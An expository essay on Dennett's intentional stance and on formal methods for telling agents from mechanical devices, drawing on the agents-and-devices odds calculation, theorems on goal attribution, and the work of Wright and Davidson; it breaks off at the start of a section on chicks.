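# The intentional stance: how to attribute preferences to a system from its behaviour

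## What it means to attribute preferences to a system

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the method and gave its standard description, but people used it long before philosophers wrote about it. A driver slows near a child on the kerb because the child wants to cross and may not have noticed the car. A shopkeeper expects the rival across the street to match a discount because the rival wants to keep its customers and believes they might leave for a lower price. The driver and the shopkeeper each attribute a want and a belief, and predict an action from the two together. "System" is a deliberately neutral word for anything whose behaviour someone is trying to predict, such as a person, a mouse, a company, a thermostat or a computer program.

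"Intentional" here refers to the way mental states are about something, as a belief may be about the weather, rather than to doing something on purpose. This sense goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, and Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, wrote the word with a capital letter to distinguish it from the everyday one. An intentional system is one whose behaviour people can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

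### Three stances towards a chess computer

Dennett's main example in the 1971 paper is a chess-playing computer. Its opponent can try to predict its next move in three ways.

An opponent who has the program can follow its instructions by hand and work out the machine's reply. This is an example of the design stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it works as designed. The predictor has to know what the parts are for, but not what they are made of, and can choose how finely to divide them. The computer could be divided into a component that generates strategies and another that tests their consequences, or more finely into transistors and switches. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) points out that almost anyone can tell from a glance at an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock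 malfunctions, and nothing in the design shows that it is about to break.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For the chess computer, this would mean tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine prints its move. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but that nobody could do it, because the machine has far too many physical variables. Unlike the design stance, the physical stance can be used to foresee breakdowns. In practice, people reserve it for breakdowns that are easy to locate, such as when a computer doesn't respond because it isn't plugged in.

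By 1971 the best chess programs were so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves by examining the program. A human player could still work out the best move and expect the machine to make it. This is the intentional stance. It requires knowledge of the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the starting position) and its information, but not of its circuits or code. If that information includes the opponent's fondness for exchanging knights for bishops, the machine's best move may differ from its best move against a stranger.

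A predictor who takes the intentional stance assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. If a flaw makes a chess program take pawns it should leave alone, the prediction will fail without warning, because the predictor has assumed that there are no such flaws. Prediction also suffers if the predictor misjudges the machine's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if the predictor is too weak a player to find the best move. This last limit matters more now than it did in 1971, because chess programs have long since overtaken the best human players. A person can predict with great confidence that the program will win, but with much less confidence how it will win.

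A predictor who moves from physics to design, and from design to rationality, needs to know less but has to assume more. The predictor can then work faster and make predictions where the other methods are out of reach, though these predictions are often coarse. Dennett pointed out that in a typical chess position, a player has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones. A predictor using the intentional stance may not be able to tell which of these the player will choose, but can rule out the rest almost at once.

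Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic, meaning that no stance is the correct one for a given object. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. A player can refuse on principle to treat the computer as though it were trying to win, but will probably lose the game.

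### The intentional strategy, step by step

In the 1981 paper Dennett turned the intentional stance into something close to a set of instructions:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

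"Ought" is not a moral word here. It refers to what a well-functioning agent in that position would believe and want.

In Dennett's everyday example, a telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and an eavesdropper hears only her side of the call. The caller, whom she addresses as "dear", is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. Mrs Gardner asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The eavesdropper predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. Dennett leaves most of the reasoning behind this prediction to the reader, but it is easy to fill in.

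Treating the caller as rational is enough to predict much of what the caller will do. For example, someone who gets out of a car to buy wine for a dinner at home will get back in afterwards. The eavesdropper hardly notices assuming this, but the prediction depends on it.

The observer next attributes beliefs to the caller. Dennett's working rule is to attribute all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. The caller knows the way to the house from living there, and knows from the request that Mrs Gardner is expecting wine. The rule leaves out facts of no interest to the caller, such as the number of lamp posts along the route, however often the caller has driven past them. It also makes false beliefs the exception. An observer who attributes a false belief must explain how it arose, and that explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. If the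 caller drives to a wine shop that closed last month, the mistaken belief that it is open comes from a correct memory of buying wine there.

Dennett starts with a short list of desires that need no further justification: survival, the absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Other desires follow as means to an end. The caller wants the dinner to go well, so wants wine, and so wants to stop at a shop. What people say adds detail that an observer could not otherwise guess, as when a customer in Dennett's example orders a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of chilled white Burgundy. But speech can also make desires look more exact than they are, because asking for something often forces people to specify more than they had in mind. An observer who treats every detail of the order as a fixed preference will attribute too much.

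The prediction follows from simple practical reasoning. It could be wrong, because the car might break down, but Dennett considers it a good bet. He compares the eavesdropper with an imaginary Martian who predicts the same arrival from physics alone. The Martian has to calculate, among many other things, that the car will brake at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The eavesdropper predicts the arrival correctly without knowing about the intersection, which Dennett took as a sign that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in human behaviour. That claim needs its own defence.

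The strategy does not depend on speech. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and cheese at another on the right, anyone would predict that it will go right. Dennett observed that this prediction does not depend on familiarity with maze experiments or with the mouse's training. Observers make it by attributing to the mouse a belief about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid danger. Dennett justified the assumption that a mouse believes and wants roughly what it should by appealing to natural selection, which favours creatures that respond suitably to common events in their surroundings. Competent programming justifies the same assumption about a chess computer. If neither evolution nor a designer has shaped a system, the assumption needs some other support.

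When a prediction fails, people usually revise what they took the system to know, or how much they took it to care about each of its goals, before concluding that it is irrational. If no car appears on Mrs Gardner's drive, perhaps the caller misheard the time, or perhaps the boss had other plans. This is usually sensible, but an observer who may adjust beliefs and desires freely can defend almost any attribution. Dennett's example is a man standing under a tree. His standing there is evidence that he believes it is raining if we assume he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry if we assume he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett replied that we can escape this circularity in the long run, because people's beliefs and desires generally fit their circumstances. That is reassuring about ordinary people, but much less so about an unfamiliar system or one that makes the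 same mistake every time.

### Behaviour, policy, preference, utility and belief

Dennett could use his terms loosely because his examples were familiar, but measuring preferences requires stricter definitions. A small example from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, introduces them. Mr Jones has a lawn and a sprinkler, which he can turn on or leave off.

A gardener's behaviour is what he does on particular occasions, such as watering on Monday and not on Tuesday. His policy is the rule that links what he observes to what he does, such as "water when the grass looks dry". The rule can be probabilistic, such as "when the grass looks dry, water nine times out of ten". An observer sees the behaviour and has to infer the policy. Suppose the gardener waters only when the grass looks dry, while his neighbour waters on odd dates regardless of the weather. If the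 grass looks dry on the odd dates and no others one week, the two will behave identically that week despite their different policies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, which may be a group, and comparative because it ranks one item against another. When used to explain behaviour, a preference is a ranking of outcomes that an observer attributes to a system. The ranking is of outcomes rather than objects because whether someone would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to keep warm or build a shelter. The comparison also makes a preference more informative than a desire. Knowing that Mr Jones wants a green lawn doesn't tell us what he would give up for it, but if he prefers a green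 lawn with a water bill to a brown lawn without one, we know he would pay the bill to have it.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Let A be a lawn that rain keeps green at no cost, B a green lawn with a water bill, and C a brown lawn with no bill. If Mr Jones prefers A to B and B to C, any function u with u(A) > u(B) > u(C) represents his preferences. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 2 and 1, because only their order matters at this stage. A utility function can represent preferences only if they are complete, meaning that they cover every pair of outcomes, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If Mr Jones also preferred C to A, his preferences would be circular, and no numbers could represent them.

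To say how strongly Mr Jones prefers one outcome to another, the observer needs more than a ranking. The usual method, which Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, is to consider gambles. Suppose the observer sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and Mr Jones is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. Then u(B) equals the gamble's expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The observer can now say that the step from C to B is four times as large as the step from B to A. The zero and unit are still arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius.

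Utility in this sense is a numerical representation of preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the preferences come first. Many earlier economists used the word to mean pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued at the start of the twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In the modern usage, an economist who writes down a utility function for a company does not claim that the company enjoys its profits.

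Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as desires. On the definitions that List (2025) gives in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a belief represents how the world is, while a desire represents a goal or ranks several possible goals. If Mr Jones expects rain tonight, he will leave the sprinkler off even if he wants a green lawn, and an observer who has not seen the forecast may wrongly conclude that he has stopped caring about the grass.

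### Prediction, reasons and minds

When people talk about what a machine or an animal "wants", they mix up three questions: whether the attribution helps predict the system's behaviour, whether the system acts because of the effects of its actions, and whether it has a mind. The answers can differ for the same system.

Whether the attribution helps prediction depends partly on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat gains nothing by saying that it believes the room is cold, but a chess player facing a strong program may have no other way to predict its moves. Dennett wrote that we are free to choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that how well it works for anyone who takes it is an objective fact.

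Acting for a reason means doing something because of its expected consequences. Mr Jones waters the lawn because watering makes it green, and MacDermott and colleagues note that he probably would not bother if his grass needed no water. An ordinary thermostat would not adapt in this way. If someone replaced the boiler with a cooling unit, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. We can predict the thermostat's behaviour well by assuming that it wants the room warm, but only until the replacement. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Whether a system would adapt is a causal question, and we cannot answer it just by predicting the system's behaviour successfully under constant conditions.

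Dennett introduced the concept of an intentional system in 1971 to avoid the separate question of whether the system has a mind. The definition leaves open whether the chess computer is conscious, has moral standing or "really" has beliefs. A player who speaks instead of the machine's information store and goal specifications will predict the same move. Ten years later Dennett went further and held that anything the intentional strategy predicts well is a believer in the full sense. List treats predictive success as evidence of agency rather than as its definition. An observer can estimate a system's preferences without taking a side in this dispute.

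An observer who watches a system, and can perhaps experiment on it, must say what it prefers and how far to trust that answer. The observer first compares the intentional explanation with a mechanical one and tests whether consequences drive the behaviour. This test requires deciding where the system ends and how long it has to adapt. The observer then identifies the system's goals, estimates how it ranks outcomes and how consistently it pursues them, and separates the ranking from the system's beliefs and mistakes. The result must then predict behaviour the observer did not use to produce it.

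## Comparing the intentional explanation with a mechanical one

An intentional explanation is worth having only if it does better than the best explanation without goals. It can do better by predicting more accurately, or by predicting equally well from a shorter description. Any behaviour fits some goal, so fitting the behaviour is not enough.

Dennett's example was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett rejected this explanation because it gives an observer no new predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and he had chosen the belief and desire to match. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine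 a stone that craves cheese. Because the stone cannot move, its behaviour would be the same whether it was doing its best to reach the cheese or doing nothing in particular.

### Every system has some goal-and-belief reading

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) state this worry as a theorem and prove it. They start from a system's complete policy, which covers every possible sequence of observations and so contains more information than any real observer has. They pair the policy with an imagined environment, which receives the system's actions and sends back observations. At each step the environment may also produce a "success", which the system cannot observe. The goal is to make success happen at least once.

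If no other policy is more likely to succeed in the imagined environment than the system's own, an observer can consistently treat the system as though it believed it was there and wanted to succeed. The environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings, because it represents what the system believes, which may be false.

Every policy has at least one intentional explanation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper, describes a "doom" environment in which every policy has zero probability of success, so all policies are equally good and therefore optimal. An observer can then explain any system's behaviour by saying that it believes it is doomed and acts accordingly. But this explanation fits every policy equally well, so it can't predict what the system will do.

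A reading predicts behaviour completely only if exactly one policy is optimal under it. McGregor and his co-authors proved that a policy can be the only optimal one under some reading if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it leaves nothing to chance.

Every deterministic policy has such a reading. For example, a machine that moves left, right, left, right for ever could be in an environment that gives it a one-in-two chance of success at each step while it keeps to this sequence, and no chance once it departs from it. Only the exact sequence is optimal, because a machine that never departs is certain to succeed eventually, while one that first departs at step 4 has had three chances and succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. A similar environment can be built for any deterministic policy. If the policy responds to observations, the environment must send every possible observation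 with nonzero probability, because otherwise parts of the policy would not affect success.

Random policies fail because, although they may be optimal, they are never the only optimum. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether its first move is left or right. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for a machine that always starts left and one that always starts right. The average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one, so at least one of these machines does at least as well as the coin-tosser.

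This changes if the comparison covers only systems with limited memory. A driver who needs the second exit from a motorway, but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first, does best by deciding at random whether to turn off at each exit.

McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Every deterministic system, however simple, is uniquely optimal for something, so an observer cannot identify agents by looking for a distinctive kind of behaviour. The authors also concede that their framework cannot yet rank one reading above another. They doubt that anyone will find it useful to explain a system by its belief that it must act exactly as it does. The left-right machine shows why, since its tailor-made goal contains the whole sequence and anyone able to state that goal already has a complete mechanical description.

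### Short descriptions and real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to separate useful descriptions from empty ones. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots, all from the same rule. The rule prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white in each row, which produces five black bars. His program then corrupted the dots at random, more heavily in some frames than in others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a nearly clean frame can be sent in far fewer as the rule plus a list of exceptions.

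Dennett borrowed a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description shorter than the series itself can reproduce it. According to Dennett, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the data itself, whether or not anyone has found it.

It takes about 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900. If nine dots are wrong, listing them takes about 90 bits, and the rule still saves many bits. Listing exceptions one by one stops saving bits at around 90 wrong dots, though a more efficient code can still save some beyond that. The best code needs about 730 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, the noise has destroyed the pattern and the rule saves nothing.

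Dennett pointed out that giving each frame a name and sending only the name would not improve on such codes. The scheme would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, so the names would themselves be 900 bits long. The tailor-made goals in the theorem are like these names. There is one for every deterministic policy, so saying which goal a system has takes as much information as describing its policy. A goal helps only when stating it takes much less information than recording the behaviour.

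The intentional explanation can save an enormous amount of work even when the mechanical one is perfect. Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is either on or off, and its next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. Nothing in this world is hidden or uncertain. Yet a suitable arrangement of about ten trillion cells could work as a general-purpose computer, and therefore play chess.

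An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to all those cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. Another observer who has realised that the arrangement plays chess could take the intentional stance instead. This is riskier, partly because stray debris on the grid may break the machine, but it is the only method a person could carry out in their head.

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the imaginary Martian who predicts from physics alone in an objection. He suggested that intentional explanations make prediction easier only because the observer is limited. Such Martians could predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone.

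Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians predict the exact motions of the broker's fingers on the telephone and vibrations of the broker's vocal cords. But this broker or another could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Martians who did not see this would be missing a real pattern, even if all their predictions came true. The pattern is that all these movements are ways of ordering the shares. Dennett's reply shows that the pattern is there to find, but not that the Martians need it to predict anything.

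Some short descriptions, such as the rule for the black bars, don't mention goals. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett (1993) proposed a test for when a description should include them. He imagined a water animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The same stimulus always produces the same response, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing to the explanation.

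A second animal finds food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. In each of these situations the animal can do something that will bring it food, and the movements it makes tend to do so. If we leave food out of the description, we are left with a collection of unrelated reflexes. Bennett's unity condition requires that a goal unify behaviour in this way. An observer can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow, without knowing which movements it will make. Each chase may still have its own chemical explanation, and Bennett accepted that this might be the deeper one. The condition also allows for error, because an unsuccessful movement counts if the situation resembles others in which it would have brought food.

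*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies the comparison to a falling stone, which follows a parabola. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we can predict roughly where it will end up but not its path, since a straight line would satisfy that desire just as well. Newtonian mechanics gives the stone's position at every moment from its starting position and velocity and the strength of gravity. We could add that the stone likes parabolas, but that "desire" would only restate the mechanical law.

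Their opposite case is the policy network of the go-playing program AlphaGo. The network plays go at a high level just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it consists mostly of a very long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at go takes a few words to state. The thermostat falls between the stone and the network because its mechanical and intentional descriptions are about equally simple.

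### Calculating the odds

Orseau and his co-authors turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the system has observed and done so far. They describe an agent by a utility function. The observer works out which actions would best serve that function and expects the system to take one of them most of the time. Any system can be described either way, so the observer checks which kind of description gives the higher probability to what the system did.

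The test case is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves.

A device on this grid reacts to only two things: the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations. With four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, rules that involve no chance. The calculation takes a weighted average, called a mixture, over all the rules, including random ones, so the observer does not have to guess which rule applies. The first time the triangle meets a given situation, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, left has a probability of 2/5 the next time that situation arises, and 3/6 the time after that if it goes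 left again.

The mixture of agents covers four goals, one for each balloon, each with a weight of 1/4. For each goal, the observer works out the quickest routes from every cell. At each step, an agent makes a move along one of these routes with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε in advance, so they average over all values from 0 to 1.

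Let D be the probability that the mixture of devices gives to the triangle's moves, and A the probability that the mixture of agents gives to them. The observer starts with equal priors, treating "device" and "agent" as equally likely before seeing any moves. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | moves) = ½A / (½A + ½D) = A / (A + D).

The probability of any particular sequence of moves is tiny, so the negative log likelihood is more convenient to work with. This is −ln D for devices and −ln A for agents, and a lower number means a better prediction.

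In one run the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The negative log likelihoods are 18.16 for devices and 11.31 for agents. This means that D is e^−18.16, or about 1 in 77 million, while A is e^−11.31, or about 1 in 82,000. Neither number says much alone, but their ratio does:

A / D = e^(18.16 − 11.31) = e^6.85 ≈ 944.

The odds are 944 to 1 in favour of an agent, so the probability of an agent is 944/945, or about 0.999.

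The same figures also measure description length. Dividing them by ln 2 converts them to bits. An ideal code based on the mixture of devices would need about 26 bits to record the run, while one based on the mixture of agents would need about 16. In this calculation, better prediction therefore means a shorter description. The agent description does well because a single goal determines most of the moves, including those in places the triangle has not yet visited, whereas a device has to learn its response to each situation separately.

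The next table gives the results for four runs, with the odds calculated from the likelihoods. The goal-switching run appears twice because Orseau and his co-authors scored it with two mixtures of agents.

| Run | Devices | Agents | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 944 to 1 for agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
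| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |
| Goal-switching, agents keep one goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | about 1 trillion to 1 for device |
| Goal-switching, agents may change goal | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 700 trillion to 1 for agent |

The triangle's roundabout route to the blue balloon takes 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough. Yet the odds in favour of an agent are about a hundred times higher than for the straight run, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a system that only reacted to the cell in front of it would be unlikely to get there. The odds therefore measure how strongly the moves favour the intentional description over the mechanical one, not how well the triangle pursues its goal.

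For the random run, the odds of 12 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but they are not good evidence that it follows a mechanical rule. An observer who gave each move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either mixture. The calculation allows only two explanations, so when both are poor, the odds favour the less poor one. Before relying on the odds, an observer should check that at least one of the explanations beats pure chance.

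### What the answer depends on

The prior is the most obvious influence on the result. Someone who initially thought devices a thousand times more likely than agents would be almost undecided after the straight run, because odds of 944 to 1 for an agent would roughly cancel odds of 1,000 to 1 against. A longer run could outweigh even that prior if the triangle kept behaving as an agent would.

The list of candidate goals can matter far more. In the goal-switching run, the triangle sets off towards one balloon but turns towards the green one before reaching it. If every agent must keep the same goal throughout, this looks like a very clumsy attempt to reach any single balloon, and the odds favour the device explanation by a trillion to one. If agents can change goals, with a probability that falls as the run goes on (1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*), the same moves favour the intentional explanation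 by about 700 trillion to one.

Adding a goal for every possible path would achieve nothing. Over 20 steps there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sequences of moves. If each had its own goal and all the goals had equal weight, every sequence would have a probability of 1 in 4²⁰ and a score of 20 × ln 4 = 27.7, the same as guessing at random. The calculation is therefore still useful even though, by a theorem, every deterministic system is optimal for some goal. A goal that fits the observed moves exactly does exist, but there are so many others like it that each must have a tiny weight. The four balloons do better because the observer chose them before seeing the moves.

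McGregor and colleagues nevertheless regard their result as a challenge to the agents-and-devices approach, which assumes that the observer already has well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. This assumption matters because the comparison depends on which mechanical models are included. The devices on the grid can detect only what is one cell ahead and store only their last move. A device that also received its position as input could follow a table giving the right move for every cell, and so reach the magenta balloon by the quickest route every time.

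Orseau and colleagues also consider an ideal observer who allows every device that a computer program could describe, and gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2^−*n*. Some of these programs contain a goal and a procedure for finding the best way to achieve it. The device description is therefore longer than the agent description by at most the fixed length of that procedure, so the odds in favour of an agent cannot rise above a fixed limit, however long the observer watches.

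One remedy is to penalise devices for computing time as well as length. But the observer works out an agent's best actions without any such penalty, so almost everything may then look like an agent. The paper suggests balancing this with a heavier penalty for complicated goals. A fair comparison is hard to find because the two kinds of explanation can overlap. If a mechanical explanation may include planning, then an agent is one kind of device, and the observer is asking whether the best mechanical explanation contains a planner and a goal.

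Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that scores meant to measure it show only how well a formal model fits a system. In their example, a mouse heading for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals may predict the same route. A calculation that includes only one of these goals may correctly favour describing the mouse as an agent rather than a device, but still misidentify what it wants.

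Their argument shows that the observer chooses which models to compare, but how well each model fits is not a matter of opinion. Anyone who uses the same devices, goals and priors will get 944 to 1 for the straight run. The odds mean little without a list of the models compared, and they are more convincing if they stay high when someone adds better mechanical models.

Even then, the result concerns only the moves. According to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), systems with the same outward behaviour can work very differently inside. A program that searches the grid for the magenta balloon and a program that replays a stored list of moves could both produce the straight run and score 944 to 1. An observer would have to move the balloon to tell them apart.

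### Why an impression of purpose is weak evidence

People seldom calculate any of this. They watch something move, and it seems to want something. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, the psychologists Heider and Simmel (1944) showed how easily this happens. Their film, about two and a half minutes long, shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that the experimenters moved a short distance between exposures.

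They showed the film to 34 students and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" at the end. The other 33 described living beings, usually people but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room and then escapes with the man she prefers.

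These viewers' story does well if we judge descriptions by how short they are. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the disc, explaining that a purely geometrical account would be too complicated and hard to follow. But the pattern in the story came from the people who arranged the cardboard, and the story doesn't help predict what the disc would do if someone left it alone on a table.

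The experimenters also ran the film backwards for 44 other students, and all but two of them still described human actions. Their stories varied more. One saw a prisoner escaping execution, and another saw a husband and wife arguing over a child. This result is weaker evidence that people see human actions unprompted, because the questionnaire asked what kind of person each shape was. The students who saw the film forwards and wrote freely had no such prompt.

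An impression of purpose is good evidence only if people are much more likely to have it when the purpose is real. 33 of the 34 people who watched this film had it about cardboard shapes. If everyone who watched a real agent move in the same way also had it, the impression would be only about 1.03 times (34/33) as likely for the agent as for the cardboard. An observer who began undecided would then raise the probability of an agent from 50% to just under 51%. Other moving shapes might mislead fewer people, since this film was made to be watched as a series of events. But an observer who doesn't know how often the impression arises without a real purpose cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

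## Testing whether consequences drive the behaviour

A rock that falls into a pipe may happen to be exactly the right size to block it. *Discovering Agents* uses this example to show that a good fit between a system's behaviour and a goal is not enough to attribute the goal to the system. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it would behave the same way in a wider pipe, where the water would flow past it. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit also behaves in a way that fits a goal, but it would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

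The odds for the triangle on the grid depend only on its moves, so they don't reflect this difference. *Discovering Agents* adds that the method Orseau and colleagues used has little data when a system makes a single choice between two options. The record of that choice is one bit long, and no description in terms of goals can be shorter. The observer therefore has to ask what the system would do if its actions had different effects and, where possible, change the effects to find out.

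### Having a reason and acting for it

Most effects of an action are not reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the example of someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. The person meant to turn on the light but not to alert anyone.

It is harder to tell whether an effect drives someone's behaviour when they know about the effect and welcome it. Suppose Mr Jones knows that the spray from his sprinkler drifts over the fence and annoys a neighbour he dislikes. He has two reasons to turn the sprinkler on, a green lawn and an annoyed neighbour. He may be acting for both, or only for the lawn. Either reason would explain the watering, so an observer cannot tell whether he is acting for a reason just by checking that it fits what he does.

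The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Davidson argued that the reason for which Mr Jones waters is the one that causes him to do it. This became the basis of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory of action. On this theory, people act intentionally when mental states such as desires and beliefs both make sense of the action from their own point of view and cause it in the right way. Some philosophers hold instead that a reason explains an action by revealing its goal, without being a cause. They need another way to say which of his two goals Mr Jones was pursuing.

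If the reason is a cause, we can test for it. Suppose the wind changes and the spray no longer reaches the neighbour. If Mr Jones waters only for the lawn, he will carry on as before.

The words "in the right way" rule out deviant causal chains, in which a desire or intention causes the event that would satisfy it, but by accident. Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope and intends to let go, to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. He has not acted, even though his intention caused the movement he intended. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a nephew driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

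An observer learns more by changing which action would achieve the outcome than by changing only whether the present action would. If the climber had believed that letting go would not rid him of the weight, he would not have loosened his grip, because he would not have formed the intention or lost his nerve. Changing that belief therefore does not distinguish his slip from a deliberate release. Suppose instead that he had needed a different movement to rid himself of the weight, such as opening a clip with his free hand. A climber carrying out the intention would have opened the clip, while the unnerved climber's fingers would still have slipped on the rope.

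### Wright's analysis

Larry Wright, another philosopher, defined purposeful behaviour without mentioning minds. In his article *Explanation and Teleology* (1972) and his book *Teleological Explanations* (1976), he proposed that a system does B for the sake of G when:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The rock in the pipe meets the first condition because its position tends to stop the water. It fails the second, since it is there only because it happened to fall.

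Explaining an action by its purpose can seem to make a future event cause a present one. Mr Jones waters today so that the grass will be green next week, but next week's grass cannot cause today's watering, and a drought may kill it first. Wright's second condition avoids this problem by explaining the watering by a fact that is already true when Mr Jones turns on the tap, which is that watering tends to make grass green. This fact affects him through earlier causes, such as his memory of what happened last summer. In other systems, natural selection or training may link the behaviour to the fact that it tends to have a certain result.

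Wright's conditions admit some cases they should exclude, such as one Christopher Boorse described in 1976. A scientist notices chlorine gas escaping from a broken hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak tends to knock people out and continues because it does, so by Wright's conditions the hose leaks in order to knock out the scientist. The leak also passes a simple test, since the scientist would have repaired the hose if the gas had been harmless. But the hose would not leak faster to compensate if an open window kept the gas away from him. As with the climber, the behaviour stays the same when the outcome requires something different.

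### Purpose as negative feedback

An earlier definition of purpose came from research on control systems. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that behaviour is purposeful in the relevant sense when negative feedback controls it. A system with negative feedback detects the difference between its current state and its goal and acts to reduce it. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, turns towards the ship whenever it is off course. The idea became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

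This account has trouble when the goal object is missing. The torpedo's error is its distance or angle from an actual ship. But a cat may wait at a mousehole after the mouse has gone, and a person may search a cupboard for wine that someone else has drunk. Each still has a goal, but there is no object to send back a signal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object.

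A defender of the feedback account can reply that the goal is an internal target, which the system compares with what it perceives. The cat then needs only a target that the sight of a mouse would satisfy. But the observer can no longer identify the goal by looking for an object that the cat is moving towards. Wright's analysis handles the case more easily. The cat waits because waiting at mouseholes tends to produce mice, and that explanation holds even if this hole is empty.

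### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Negative feedback reduces error only while the system's movements have their usual effects. If someone swapped the torpedo's steering connections, each correction would turn it further from the ship, and the larger error would make it turn harder, which engineers call positive feedback. A system that acted because of the effects of its movements would have to reverse those movements after the swap.

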